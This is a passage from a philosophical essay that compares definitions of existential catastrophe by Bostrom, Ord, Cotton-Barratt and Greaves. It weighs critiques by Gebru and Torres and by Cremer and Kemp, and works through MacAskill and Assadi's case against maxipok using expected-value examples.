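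Gebru and Torres make a harsher argument from history in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements whose members tend to expect that technology will transform the human condition. They mainly criticize the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual task. They argue that the values behind this effort come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

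Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes Gebru and Torres's reasons. Early eugenicists tried to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children, and twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. Since the 1990s, genetic engineering has seemed to offer similar improvements within a single generation. Gebru and Torres also find discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ in today's movements, along with a belief that humanity faces either utopia or apocalypse. In this belief, the apocalypse is existential risk, which Torres describes in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* as any event that would permanently prevent people from creating "a techno-utopian world among the heavens".

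Neither of Bostrom's definitions contains the term "techno-utopian". Torres's description follows from the 2013 version only if a techno-utopian future is the only kind that is desirable enough. Bostrom's estimates of future lives suggest that he considers such a future extremely good, but the definition allows for other views of which futures are desirable enough.

A concept's history can still give us reasons to look for bias. If eugenic ideas shaped the field, we would expect traces of them in what its founders feared, and there is at least one. According to Globaia's guide to their article, Gebru and Torres point out that Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic pressures", meaning the supposed genetic decline of a population, among the existential risks. This is better evidence than a shared ancestry because Bostrom wrote it himself. But it concerns his list of threats, and deleting the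 entry would not change the definition.

Bostrom's example of the unconscious machines counts against the idea that he values intelligence above everything else, although the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" in his definition might seem to reflect a preoccupation with intelligence.

### One ideology or several beliefs

Gebru and Torres's argument relies on the movements belonging together. Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely state, such as that the future will soon become very strange. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both hold such assumptions, yet Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives. Brennan compares this to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but both believe in elections. Someone can worry about advanced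 AI without being a transhumanist, so inferring the whole set of beliefs from one of them is a mistake.

The interviewer R. U. Sirius, who is part of the transhumanist world, reacts similarly in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, suspecting that even many transhumanist readers would find the projections of trillions of future people fantastical. The philosopher Ray Brassier also accepts some of these beliefs without others, but divides them differently. He defends using technology to remake the human condition, but for the sake of social justice, and opposes what he sees as Bostrom's right-wing version of the idea.

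Gebru and Torres partly anticipate this reply. According to Jaiswal, they acknowledge that not everyone who works toward AGI holds these views, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race to build it. That may be enough for an argument about AGI, but it doesn't show that everyone who uses Bostrom's definition has to accept the ideologies.

Cremer and Kemp are more careful on this point. They call the techno-utopian approach an "ideal type", a simplified model that real cases match only in part, and compare it to capitalism, which people can discuss in general even though capitalist countries differ. In a footnote to the preprint, they say that their criticisms apply to whichever elements a given publication relies on. This rule is fair, but it means that anyone who faults a particular author for transhumanism has to find transhumanism in that author's argument.

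### Genocide and the rule about scope

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods attack the values in Bostrom's definition directly in their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). Their chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* starts from existentialist philosophy, in which mortality, vulnerability and dependence on others help give a human life meaning. On their reading, Bostrom treats this condition as a defect that technology should remove, so that it would be "an existential failure to remain merely human". This reading is reasonable for his 2002 classes of existential risk but too strong for the 2013 ones. A response published by Social Epistemology calls the critique fruitful, but says it is a coincidence that existentialism and existential risk share the word "existential".

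Schuster and Woods want people to judge risk by starting from concrete suffering, such as that caused by colonialism and racism. They draw on the literary theorist Claire Colebrook, who argues that on Bostrom's view, the loss of intelligent life counts as extinction, while the loss of other lives would count "merely" as genocide.

The distinction follows from how Bostrom sorts disasters by scope and intensity. As Torres explained in 2015, an existential risk has to be "terminal" in intensity and "transgenerational" in scope, meaning it affects everyone alive and every generation that could come later. A genocide is terminal for its victims, and the people it destroys will have no later generations. But because it affects only one part of humanity, even a complete genocide is not an existential risk under this definition.

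Leaving an event out of a category does not imply that it is a lesser wrong. A definition that covered only human extinction would also leave out genocide, and it would not be techno-utopian. The objection that Bostrom's definition excludes genocide therefore has little to do with technological maturity. It has more force against the priorities that people derive from the category. Beard and Torres include genocides among the disasters that Bostrom's outlook may reduce to "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Someone who concludes from this outlook that preventing genocide is unimportant relies on maxipok and the estimates of future lives, as well as the definition.

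A more extreme case does cause trouble for the definition itself. It resembles Torres's example of the uploaded extremist, but the killers are ordinary human beings. Suppose one nation murders the other nine tenths of humanity, and its descendants build a free, happy and technologically mature civilization. Bostrom's definition does not count the murder of more than seven billion people as an existential catastrophe, unless a future that began this way can't be "desirable". Many people would take this as a reason not to use the category to decide what matters most.

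In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) apply the objection about scope to AI research. They argue that racism against Black people has been catastrophic by any reasonable standard, but that the AI safety field reserves the word for dangers to everyone. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

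This result is partly due to their method. They assigned each paper to exactly one field, and their definitions placed research on discrimination under AI ethics, so a paper mainly about racial harm would rarely have counted as safety research. Even so, a safety paper could have mentioned race in passing, and eight out of 2,182 is very few. The study is good evidence that two groups of researchers work on different harms, but it isn't evidence about whether a definition of existential catastrophe should include both.

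### How few people share the values

Cremer and Kemp have only limited evidence that the techno-utopian values are rare. They cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Total utilitarianism is a kind of consequentialism, so if the philosophers classified themselves correctly, at most 23.6 percent were total utilitarians.

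That figure doesn't measure how many of them accept the total view, which ranks outcomes but leaves open what people may do to bring about the better ones. A philosopher who thinks it wrong to kill one innocent person to save five is not a consequentialist, but she can still believe that a future with more happy people in it is better. Bostrom's definition needs a judgment about which futures are desirable, and a question about consequentialism doesn't measure people's views on that.

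The figure also does not show that consequentialism is less popular than its rivals. Cremer and Kemp say that philosophers have no consensus on moral theory. Without a consensus, even the most popular theory may be held by well under half of philosophers, and a definition based on any rival to consequentialism might be just as unrepresentative.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence about transhumanism comes from a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association. Of the 760 members who replied, 90 percent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey covers only members of one association, and Cremer and Kemp themselves say it is unknown how many other people would accept a much longer life or a better memory.

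Cremer and Kemp don't claim that unpopular values are false, and they say that representativeness cannot settle the question. They are worried about power, because a few elite universities house most of the field and very rich donors pay for much of it. Their preprint lists more than $14 million in grants from Open Philanthropy to the Future of Humanity Institute alone. If such a group chooses the definition and governments then adopt it, the public may end up paying for goals that it never discussed.

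This objection applies to some of Bostrom's classes much more than to others. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories support preventing extinction, but there is no sign of similar agreement that a comfortable plateau would be a disaster. A government that adopts the definition because its voters are afraid of dying in a pandemic also adopts the goal of technological maturity, which most of those voters have probably never thought about.

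A defender could answer that we should weight moral theories by how likely each is to be true. Cremer and Kemp reply that this tends to favor total utilitarianism anyway, because far more is at stake if that theory is true. Someone who gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, and accepts an estimate of 10⁵² future lives, must still weigh the equivalent of 10⁴⁹ lives against everything else. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes can be compared across moral theories. If they can't be, it is unclear how moral uncertainty should affect the definition.

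### Whether the values are hidden

The complaint about hidden values is the weakest of the three against Bostrom, and Cremer and Kemp largely concede this. They write that his explicit commitments have "the advantage of transparency", because a stated view is easier to reject. They direct the complaint mainly at later definitions that leave "value" or "potential" open. Bostrom names technological maturity as his standard, calls existential risk a partly evaluative notion, and tells readers when he is making utilitarian assumptions. The main exception is that he describes the criterion for permanent stagnation as purely descriptive, which makes it easy to miss the judgment in treating stagnation as a catastrophe.

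Summaries of Bostrom's papers can omit values that are plain in the originals. In his 2025 review, ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the 2013 definition almost in full, then explains that it covers extinction, irrecoverable collapse and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios", but he doesn't mention a plateau. A reader who learned the concept from this explanation might readily accept it without realizing that Bostrom also applies it to a peaceful world that decided it had enough technology.

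## Ord's definition: humanity's long-term potential, with its content left open

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Unlike Bostrom's definition, Ord's doesn't list extinction separately because, as Greaves explains, a humanity that has died out has no potential left. Ord also leaves out the word "desirable" and sets no standard such as technological maturity, so his definition doesn't specify what humanity's potential consists of.

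Ord describes the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he classifies catastrophes by what remains afterwards. Extinction leaves no people, an unrecovered collapse leaves people but no civilization, and a permanent dystopia leaves civilization in a terrible form with "little or no value". In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, he gave examples of the last two: a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people have to live as foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that rules a "world in chains".

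People might welcome some of these dystopias. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia", which include a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion and a world that never recognizes some major injustice. A catastrophe also need not involve a sudden disaster. Ord compares humanity staying permanently at today's level to parents choosing not to educate their child, who may not suffer at the time but may never make up the loss.

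### Humanity as a steward

Ord uses "humanity" to include both *Homo sapiens* and any new kinds of beings that people give rise to, if those beings can act morally. Greaves therefore considers Ord's definition essentially equivalent to Bostrom's.

Ord also says he doesn't mean his focus on humanity to exclude the value of animals or the environment. He singles out humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. He told Fitch that if humans had never evolved, chimpanzees would not have worked out how to share resources among species or reduce the suffering on Earth. The brightening Sun will kill the biosphere in about a billion years unless someone intervenes, and for now only humans have any prospect of doing so. He therefore thinks of humanity as a steward of what is valuable.

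Humanity's potential thus includes the good it could do for other creatures, and any harm it might cause them can count against a future. A rich and happy civilization that keeps trillions of animals in misery forever could qualify as a dystopia under Ord's definition, depending on how much animal suffering matters.

### Safety first, ideals later

Ord says he made "a deliberate choice not to define" exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, and Greaves considers three ways to do so. "Potential" here works a little like "my eldest surviving grandchild" in a will. A lawyer can protect the inheritance for years without knowing who will receive it. Similarly, Ord wants people to protect humanity's potential before they agree on how best to use it.

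He proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its potential, and only then set out to achieve it. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his description of the first stage as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". A low risk isn't enough if it never falls any further. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last only another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead falls by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is

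(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905.

The product stays this high because the risks of all future centuries add up to only 10 percent. According to the post, a constant risk could also be acceptable if it were tiny. One chance in 100 trillion per year comes to about 1 percent over a trillion years.

The Long Reflection could last for centuries. Ord pictures a voluntary public conversation about questions such as whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common and whether their descendants should build one unified future or many different ones. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects earlier remarks by the philosopher William MacAskill, who imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. MacAskill hopes that people with very different values could support this as an intermediate goal, since more knowledge, more empathy and more time to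 think would help almost any of them. He expects that we are making serious moral mistakes today, as Aristotle did when he defended slavery.

Humanity could also keep its potential but never use it well, an outcome Convergence Analysis distinguishes from an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the view that, without serious, coordinated efforts to promote the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. People might still reach one of those futures by aiming for it, much as engineers find the few arrangements of metal that can fly. But if the view is right, they would need to do more than keep their options open.

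### The book's picture of the future

Cremer and Kemp make five objections to leaving potential undefined. The first concerns how Ord himself describes that potential. His last chapter dwells on expansion into space, and on the book's first page he looks forward to "trillions of years, to explore billions of worlds". Cremer and Kemp therefore suspect that the definition is neutral only in the abstract.

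Ord's definition doesn't specify one good future, however. The same opening page also includes the hope of an end to disease, poverty and injustice, which people could achieve without leaving Earth. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves...*, Ord says humanity's potential is vast whether we measure it by well-being, knowledge, just societies or art. Someone devoted to any one of these would lose nearly everything she hopes for if humanity died out this century. Many rival ideals therefore depend on the same options staying open.

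Cremer and Kemp's best counterexample is a lasting society without agriculture. They observe that Ord counts a permanent return to such a society as a catastrophe, but doesn't explain why farming, cities, writing or states would help humanity fulfill its potential. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not find such a future abhorrent. In the online discussion of their preprint, one commenter replied that a future in which 48.6 percent of infants and children die is abhorrent. Another answered that the point was that some moral codes tolerate such a future and others don't.

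Ord can accept part of this objection, because his foragers are trapped. They can't develop vaccines for their children even if they all want to. People who chose to forage but could take up farming again would still have their potential. A world with farms can also have room for foragers, so keeping the options open seems to suit people who love either way of life. Even someone who cares mainly about wild nature has a reason to avoid permanent foraging, since foragers couldn't protect the biosphere when the Sun becomes too bright.

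But foragers may not survive for long beside farmers who want their land and have an army to take it. Someone could reasonably think equality will last only if nobody can build a state. Her ideal requires that option to disappear for everybody, so she can't accept a policy of keeping every option open. She may think the trapped foragers have lost very little.

Ord's one-sentence definition would allow her to say so, because it doesn't specify what potential is. His list of three forms would not, because it includes unrecovered collapse. To keep it there, he has to judge that foraging forever is far worse than what humanity could otherwise achieve. Most people would probably agree, transhumanist or not, since the deaths of so many children are reason enough. But it is still a value judgment, and he makes it before the Long Reflection has begun.

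### Protecting what nobody has defined

Cremer and Kemp also object to the order of Ord's plan. People can't tell whether they have reached existential security unless they know which events are existential catastrophes, which requires knowing what humanity's potential is. But Ord leaves that question to the Long Reflection, which comes after existential security.

People often protect something before they know what they will do with it, as when parents save for a child's education long before she has chosen a subject. Ord told Fitch that humanity today is "pluripotent", like a seed that could develop in many different ways. Nobody has to choose among those ways to see that a large asteroid would destroy that potential. Cremer and Kemp concede that almost no one would want to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike might rule out many plausibly good futures.

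People who agree that extinction is bad may disagree about other cases, because they have different reasons for thinking it bad. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it prevents future people from being born. That reason doesn't apply to a permanent halt to progress that causes no suffering or trauma. She and Ord could work together to prevent an engineered pandemic and still disagree about whether such a halt is a catastrophe.

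Desired dystopias are an even harder case. If the whole world adopted one religion forever, its believers might say that humanity had fulfilled its potential. Ord could reply that he objects to the permanence, not the religion. The believers may be right, but if they are wrong, nobody will be able to find out. This reply relies on the value of open inquiry, which is much less controversial than the value of settling the galaxy. The believers might still reject open inquiry if they think that doubt endangers people's souls.

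Even keeping humanity alive is more attractive on some views than on others. Some people think that preventing terrible futures matters far more than bringing about wonderful ones. A common argument for why they should still protect humanity is that later generations can decide not to settle space if that turns out to be the right view. MichaelA quotes a reply by the researcher Lukas Gloor, who says that this option is useful only if careful and compassionate people control the future, in which case most of the danger has already passed. Gloor worries more about futures where things go wrong and such people have no say. He still thinks the argument makes preventing extinction more important, but much less so than its supporters believe.

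### Does slowing technology protect potential?

Ord hopes to make humanity safe first and choose between ideals later. Cremer and Kemp doubt that people can separate the two, because steps that make some futures safer may rule out others. Transhumanists see slower technological progress as a threat to humanity's potential, while other people see faster progress as the threat.

This disagreement is smaller than it looks if the slowdown is temporary. Ord, like Bostrom, counts only a permanent halt as a catastrophe, and MacAskill says even 10,000 years is "absolutely nothing" for a humanity that may last for billions. A patient transhumanist could therefore accept a pause if it made the future she wants more likely. Ord told Fitch that a more mature humanity would devote as much time and talent to governing new technologies as people now devote to developing them.

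But somebody would have to enforce the pause, and the enforcers might never give up their power. Ord himself warns that institutions designed never to fail might "protectively overreach" and diminish humanity's potential in a different way.

Suppose a worldwide ban on some line of research lowers the chance of extinction by two percentage points but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by three. If both outcomes are existential catastrophes, the ban raises existential risk by one point. Someone who thinks extinction would be twice as bad as the dictatorship should still support the ban, while someone who thinks they are equally bad should oppose it. These two people agree on every probability, and each could say she was protecting humanity's potential. The decision cannot wait for a Long Reflection, because the ban affects the chance that humanity will hold one.

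Disagreements about technology can come from different beliefs about the facts as well as different values. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord considers artificial intelligence the largest risk of the next hundred years, yet his policy recommendations favor research on making advanced AI share human aims over delaying or stopping its development. They suspect that he either believes nobody can stop the technology or wants it for what it could do. The first explanation is a belief about the facts, and his recommendations alone don't show which explanation is correct.

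### Hidden values and missing measurements

Cremer and Kemp's fourth objection is that neutral wording can hide values, sometimes even from the researcher who uses it. Ord's estimate of one in six depends on some idea of which outcomes destroy humanity's potential. Readers who don't know what that idea was can't adjust the estimate to fit their own values.

Ord does tell readers that he is leaving potential undefined. The omission would matter little if nearly all of the risk came from events that almost everyone considers catastrophic, such as a pandemic that kills everybody. But the largest risk in his table, the one in ten for AI, is for a loss of control. People with different values may well disagree about how bad this would be, since that could depend on what the machines did next and whether they were conscious.

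Ord has since been more explicit about his assumption that value adds up over time. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord (2023) represents the value of humanity's situation at each moment as a curve, and equates the value of the future with the area under it. On this measure, a history that steadily improves is worth exactly as much as the same history in reverse. Robert Adams, who cares about how the human story continues as well as about its good moments, might prefer the improving one. Readers can dispute an assumption stated this clearly, but the curve leaves open what makes any moment valuable.

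Finally, Cremer and Kemp argue that the definition is too vague for a risk assessment that other researchers could repeat. It doesn't specify how much potential an event has to destroy, or how likely it has to be that the loss is permanent. Convergence Analysis would make the wording slightly more exact by referring to the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. Researchers could go further and agree on a percentage. Even without one, those who set the threshold at 75 percent and those who set it at 95 percent will both count extinction as an existential catastrophe.

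They would still need to agree on what the percentage measures. Suppose that ten futures are open to humanity and an event rules out eight of them. By a simple count, 80 percent of the potential is gone. But very little may have been lost if the remaining two are the best of the ten, and almost everything if they are the worst. Researchers can settle on a threshold by convention, but to apply it they must decide how good each future would be, and whether a wonderful but very unlikely future should count as much as a probable one.

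## Defining catastrophe as a loss of expected value

Five years before Ord's *The Precipice*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) defined an existential catastrophe in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". On this definition, a wonderful but unlikely future counts only in proportion to its probability. They arrived at the wording by thinking about two dictatorships.

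In the first example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that nobody can farm for decades, and everyone dies. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the eruption is the catastrophe. But most of the damage came from the takeover, because after it something was bound to wipe humanity out. Bostrom's definition gives the better answer because it counts the takeover as the catastrophe, since the takeover permanently and drastically destroyed humanity's potential for desirable development.

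The second dictatorship is the same except that humanity has a slight chance of escaping, which makes it unclear whether it is a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Excluding it would leave out an event that we should try to prevent for the same reasons as all the others. But if we include it and humanity later escapes, the "permanent" loss will turn out to have been temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the problem is treating potential as something that humanity either has or has lost. The takeover destroys most of that potential but not all of it, and expected value gives us a way to measure the loss.

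"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" says that "value" refers to "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", and that "desirable" works the same way in Bostrom's definition. It doesn't specify who "we" are, so each user has to supply a theory of value, and Cremer and Kemp's complaint about hidden values applies here as much as to Ord's later definition. Once a user has stated her values and probabilities, the only remaining questions are how large the lost fraction has to be and what it is a fraction of.

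### A fraction of what?

Greaves points out that the 2015 wording can fail to count human extinction as an existential catastrophe. Suppose a happy civilization of aliens, whom we will never meet, has a future worth 9,900, and humanity's future is worth 100. If humanity died out, the universe would lose only 1 percent of its expected value, which is too little to qualify. She therefore refers to the expected value "of the future of humanity", measured against her baseline of immediate, painless extinction. The value of the aliens' future is the same on both sides of this comparison, so it cancels out.

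Greaves uses only differences in value, so nobody has to decide which outcome is worth exactly zero. Temperature is similar. The zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary, so a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as a day at 10. But a fall from 20 degrees to 15 is half as large as a fall from 20 to 10, and this is also true in Fahrenheit.

On her definition, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

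EV(now) − EV(C) > α × [EV(now) − EV(X)],

where EV(now) is the expected value of the future before the event, EV(C) is what it would be if C happened, and EV(X) is what it would be under the extinction baseline. The fraction α is her cut-off of 50 or 90 percent. An event can also destroy more than 100 percent of the value at stake. If humanity's future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a dictatorship so cruel that its future is worth −50 costs 150.

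Catastrophe could instead be defined by how much value an event *actually* destroys. Greaves considers this a reasonable alternative, but it has two awkward results. First, nobody could be sure that a takeover had been an existential catastrophe as long as there was any chance of its ending. Second, trivial actions could qualify. Suppose you help a stranger cross the road. The delay slightly changes who meets whom, and therefore which children people have, and a century later one of those children becomes dictator of the world forever. Helping the stranger would then have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this only a little strange, and notes that it wouldn't give anyone a reason to stop helping strangers, since refusing to help might just as easily have led to a dictator. Using expected value avoids this second problem, because nothing we know connects helping the stranger with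 the dictatorship.

### Bad news and bad events

A definition based on expectations has to distinguish causing a catastrophe from revealing one. Greaves illustrates this with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and advanced AI makes its rule permanent, but only the regime's inner circle knows that it is permanent. Everyone else has good reason to hope that the resistance will win, until they discover the truth.

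Suppose that before the discovery they reasonably gave the resistance a 50 percent chance, and that a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 5. The discovery then reduces the expected value from 52.5 to 5, a loss of just over 90 percent, so it seems to count as an existential catastrophe even under the stricter cut-off. Yet the discovery did no damage. It revealed that the regime was already permanent, as a biopsy reveals a cancer the patient already has.

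Greaves avoids this result by calculating EV(C) with counterfactual imaging, which means holding the past fixed and working out what would follow if C happened. Another method, conditioning, means supposing that we learn C has happened and updating all our beliefs, including those about the past. Under imaging, convincing evidence that the regime is permanent would not change whether it is. If it isn't, the evidence is misleading and the regime can still fall. Each possibility keeps its probability of 50 percent, so expected value stays at 52.5 and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

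She doubts that the first method would lead to bad decisions, because people can't avoid the bad news without also giving up the chance of good news. But it might mislead someone who follows maxipok and tries only to minimize the chance of existential catastrophe. If learning the bad news counted as a catastrophe, that person would have a reason to burn the regime's files before anyone read them.

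The definition also depends on which probabilities we use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. But if the laws of physics completely determine the future, the objective chance of whatever actually happens is always 1, and no event changes the expected value. Greaves suggests that we could use the chances found in less fundamental theories, such as theories of how governments behave. John F. Kennedy presumably had this kind of chance in mind when he put the risk of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. But psychology, political science and many other theories might give different chances, and someone would have to choose among them.

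Greaves therefore prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a person's evidence supports each outcome. Whether an event counts as a catastrophe then depends on whose evidence is used and from what time. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, people in 2023 already factor it into their expectations, so by their evidence it causes no further loss. To call it a catastrophe, they have to judge it by the evidence available before it happened.

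### A dictatorship with a narrow escape

Greaves's three readings of "potential" give very different results for a dictatorship that people have a 1 percent chance of overthrowing. Let the future be worth 100 before the takeover and let extinction be worth 0. If people overthrow the regime, the future will again be worth 100. If they don't, it will be worth 5. After the takeover, the expected value is

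0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95.

Humanity has lost about 94 percent of the expected value of its future, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe under either cut-off.

If "potential" means the value of the best future that is still possible, humanity has lost nothing, because the best possible future is still worth 100. Potential in this sense may never fall. Greaves notes that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in theory put every human being back together, atom by atom. Counting only realistic futures would make the definition depend on probabilities again, because a future is realistic only if it is probable enough. It is more natural to take all the probabilities into account by using expected value.

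In a note to *The Precipice*, Ord considers another reading, on which humanity's potential is what we could expect if humanity followed the best course available. On this reading, the dictator's takeover would destroy almost none of that potential, because he and his guards are part of humanity and would step down immediately if all of humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this reading, since people worry about many of these scenarios precisely because they don't expect humanity to act well.

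This sense of "potential" may nonetheless be the closest of the three to what people ordinarily mean. A gifted student who never studies still has potential, even if her expected grades are low. Greaves thinks that "potential" is useful for defining existential catastrophe only if it means expected value, and that it is less confusing to say "expected value".

Expected value also gives a sensible result if people do escape. The takeover was still a catastrophe when it happened, and the escape later made up for it by raising their prospects from 5.95 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a rise an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They think the origin of life was probably another.

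Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if humanity enters the regime and then loses its last hope of escape, it suffers two existential catastrophes. With the numbers above, it suffers only one, because losing the 1 percent chance of escape reduces expected value from 5.95 to 5, a loss of 16 percent. The second event would remove more than half of the remaining expected value only if life under the regime were worth less than about 1, because most of that value would then lie in the hope of escape.

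If the regime's future is worth nothing, losing the last hope destroys all the expected value that remains, although that is only 1 out of the original 100. This loss counts as an existential catastrophe, whereas an earlier event that reduced expected value from 100 to 55 would not, even under the 50 percent cut-off. Because the definition measures each loss against what humanity has left, an event that does not count as an existential catastrophe can destroy far more value than one that does.

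Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent, to exclude a case that she admits is unrealistic. In this century, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them all. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life goes back to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as the loss from extinction. Greaves would rather exclude this case because the dangers that people worry about would all make things worse throughout the future.

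The word "permanent" could bring back the puzzle that Cotton-Barratt and Ord tried to solve, about a dictatorship that people eventually escape. Greaves can avoid this by applying the word to expectations. When the takeover happens, people should expect every later century to go worse than they expected before. In the sadist's case, they should expect this only until 2200.

### Maxipok and moderate losses

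The size of the fraction matters a great deal under maxipok, because a loss just below the cut-off doesn't count. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organization Forethought in January 2026, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi base their argument against the rule on such losses.

In one thought experiment, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this danger completely, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time. If the future without such a government is worth 100 provided humanity survives, its expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99, compared with 95 for the future with one. Under maxipok, people should still form the government, because it lowers the risk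 of extinction and a 5 percent loss is not an existential catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action x into two parts:

(Pₓ − P₀) × K₀ + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K₀).

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript 0 stands for doing nothing useful with one's time or money. They call the first part the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. For the world government, this gives

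(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

Someone who follows maxipok considers only the gain of 1.

Lowering the cut-off to 3 percent would make forming the world government itself an existential catastrophe, so maxipok would no longer favor it. But this would put a somewhat stuffy and authoritarian world in the same class as everyone's death, and maxipok gives no weight to differences within that class. Raising the cut-off would exclude larger losses from the definition, and maxipok would give them no weight. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would. An event that destroys 60 percent of the future's value doesn't fit that description, although it exceeds Greaves's lower cut-off.

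Moderate losses can also add up. If humanity makes fourteen permanent mistakes and each takes 5 percent of the remaining value, less than half will be left, even though none of them was an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who care about the long-term future work on all "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions change the future's expected value by at least 0.1 percent. The world government changes it by about forty times that much.

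None of this would matter much if moderate losses were very rare. Bostrom says the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. MacAskill and Assadi call a strong version of this assumption Dichotomy. It holds that nearly all the probability lies close to one of two values, one high and one near zero, and that nothing we do can bring about a future in between. If so, the only way to do much good is to make the high value more likely.

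MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for believing this. The first is that any civilization that is good enough may gradually become almost as good as possible. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. The second is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, and most surviving civilizations would come close to it. They reply that there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times worse. Bad futures would then be spread over a huge range instead of clustering near zero.

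Or perhaps the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, so that a civilization that doesn't devote itself to that use achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi don't reject this claim, but they argue it isn't enough. Different groups might divide up the galaxies. If one group used its share the best way and the others wasted theirs, the future would achieve 30 percent of its possible value if that group had 30 percent of the resources, and 31 percent if it had 31. People could do a great deal of good by slightly increasing that group's share.

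This reply works best if there are only a few groups. If thousands of groups divided the galaxies among themselves, their successes and failures might largely average out, and it would be hard for anyone today to change the average.

Moderate changes also have to last to matter as much as extinction. MacAskill and Assadi think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI system that enforced a constitution could store copies of itself in many places and check them against the original, so its goals need not drift as the goals of human institutions do. Because stars are so far apart, a group that settled a star system might be able to defend it even against a much richer attacker, so the first division of space could be permanent.

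In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, which collects his contributions to an online forum, Cotton-Barratt objects that maxipok can't be false because it is a heuristic. He thinks we should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. He also thinks that MacAskill and Assadi chose an unnecessarily strong version of Dichotomy. On a weaker version, which he finds more plausible, most lock-ins that predictably move humanity away from the best futures leave it with less than 10 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes even under the 90 percent cut-off, and someone who followed maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

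If he is right, the world government is a rare exception. Suppose that nine out of ten harmful lock-ins destroy 90 percent of the future's value, the tenth destroys 5 percent, and all ten are equally likely. The moderate one then accounts for less than 1 percent of the expected loss. Maxipok would be a good rule of thumb, though sometimes wrong, and Bostrom claimed no more than that. But nobody has a sample of permanent lock-ins from which to estimate these proportions. Cotton-Barratt himself accepts that an even split of the universe between a civilization that uses it well and one that doesn't would be an exception. Anyone who expects many groups to share the future should have less confidence in the rule.

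### Can a utopia be a catastrophe?

Both Greaves's formula and the 2015 definition measure a loss against what people could expect before the event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord contrast this with Bostrom's definition, which they read as comparing humanity's situation with the best it could reach. On that reading, merely failing to achieve something wonderful is a catastrophe. They find this unnatural, because if life never arises on a planet where it might have, it would be odd to speak of a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

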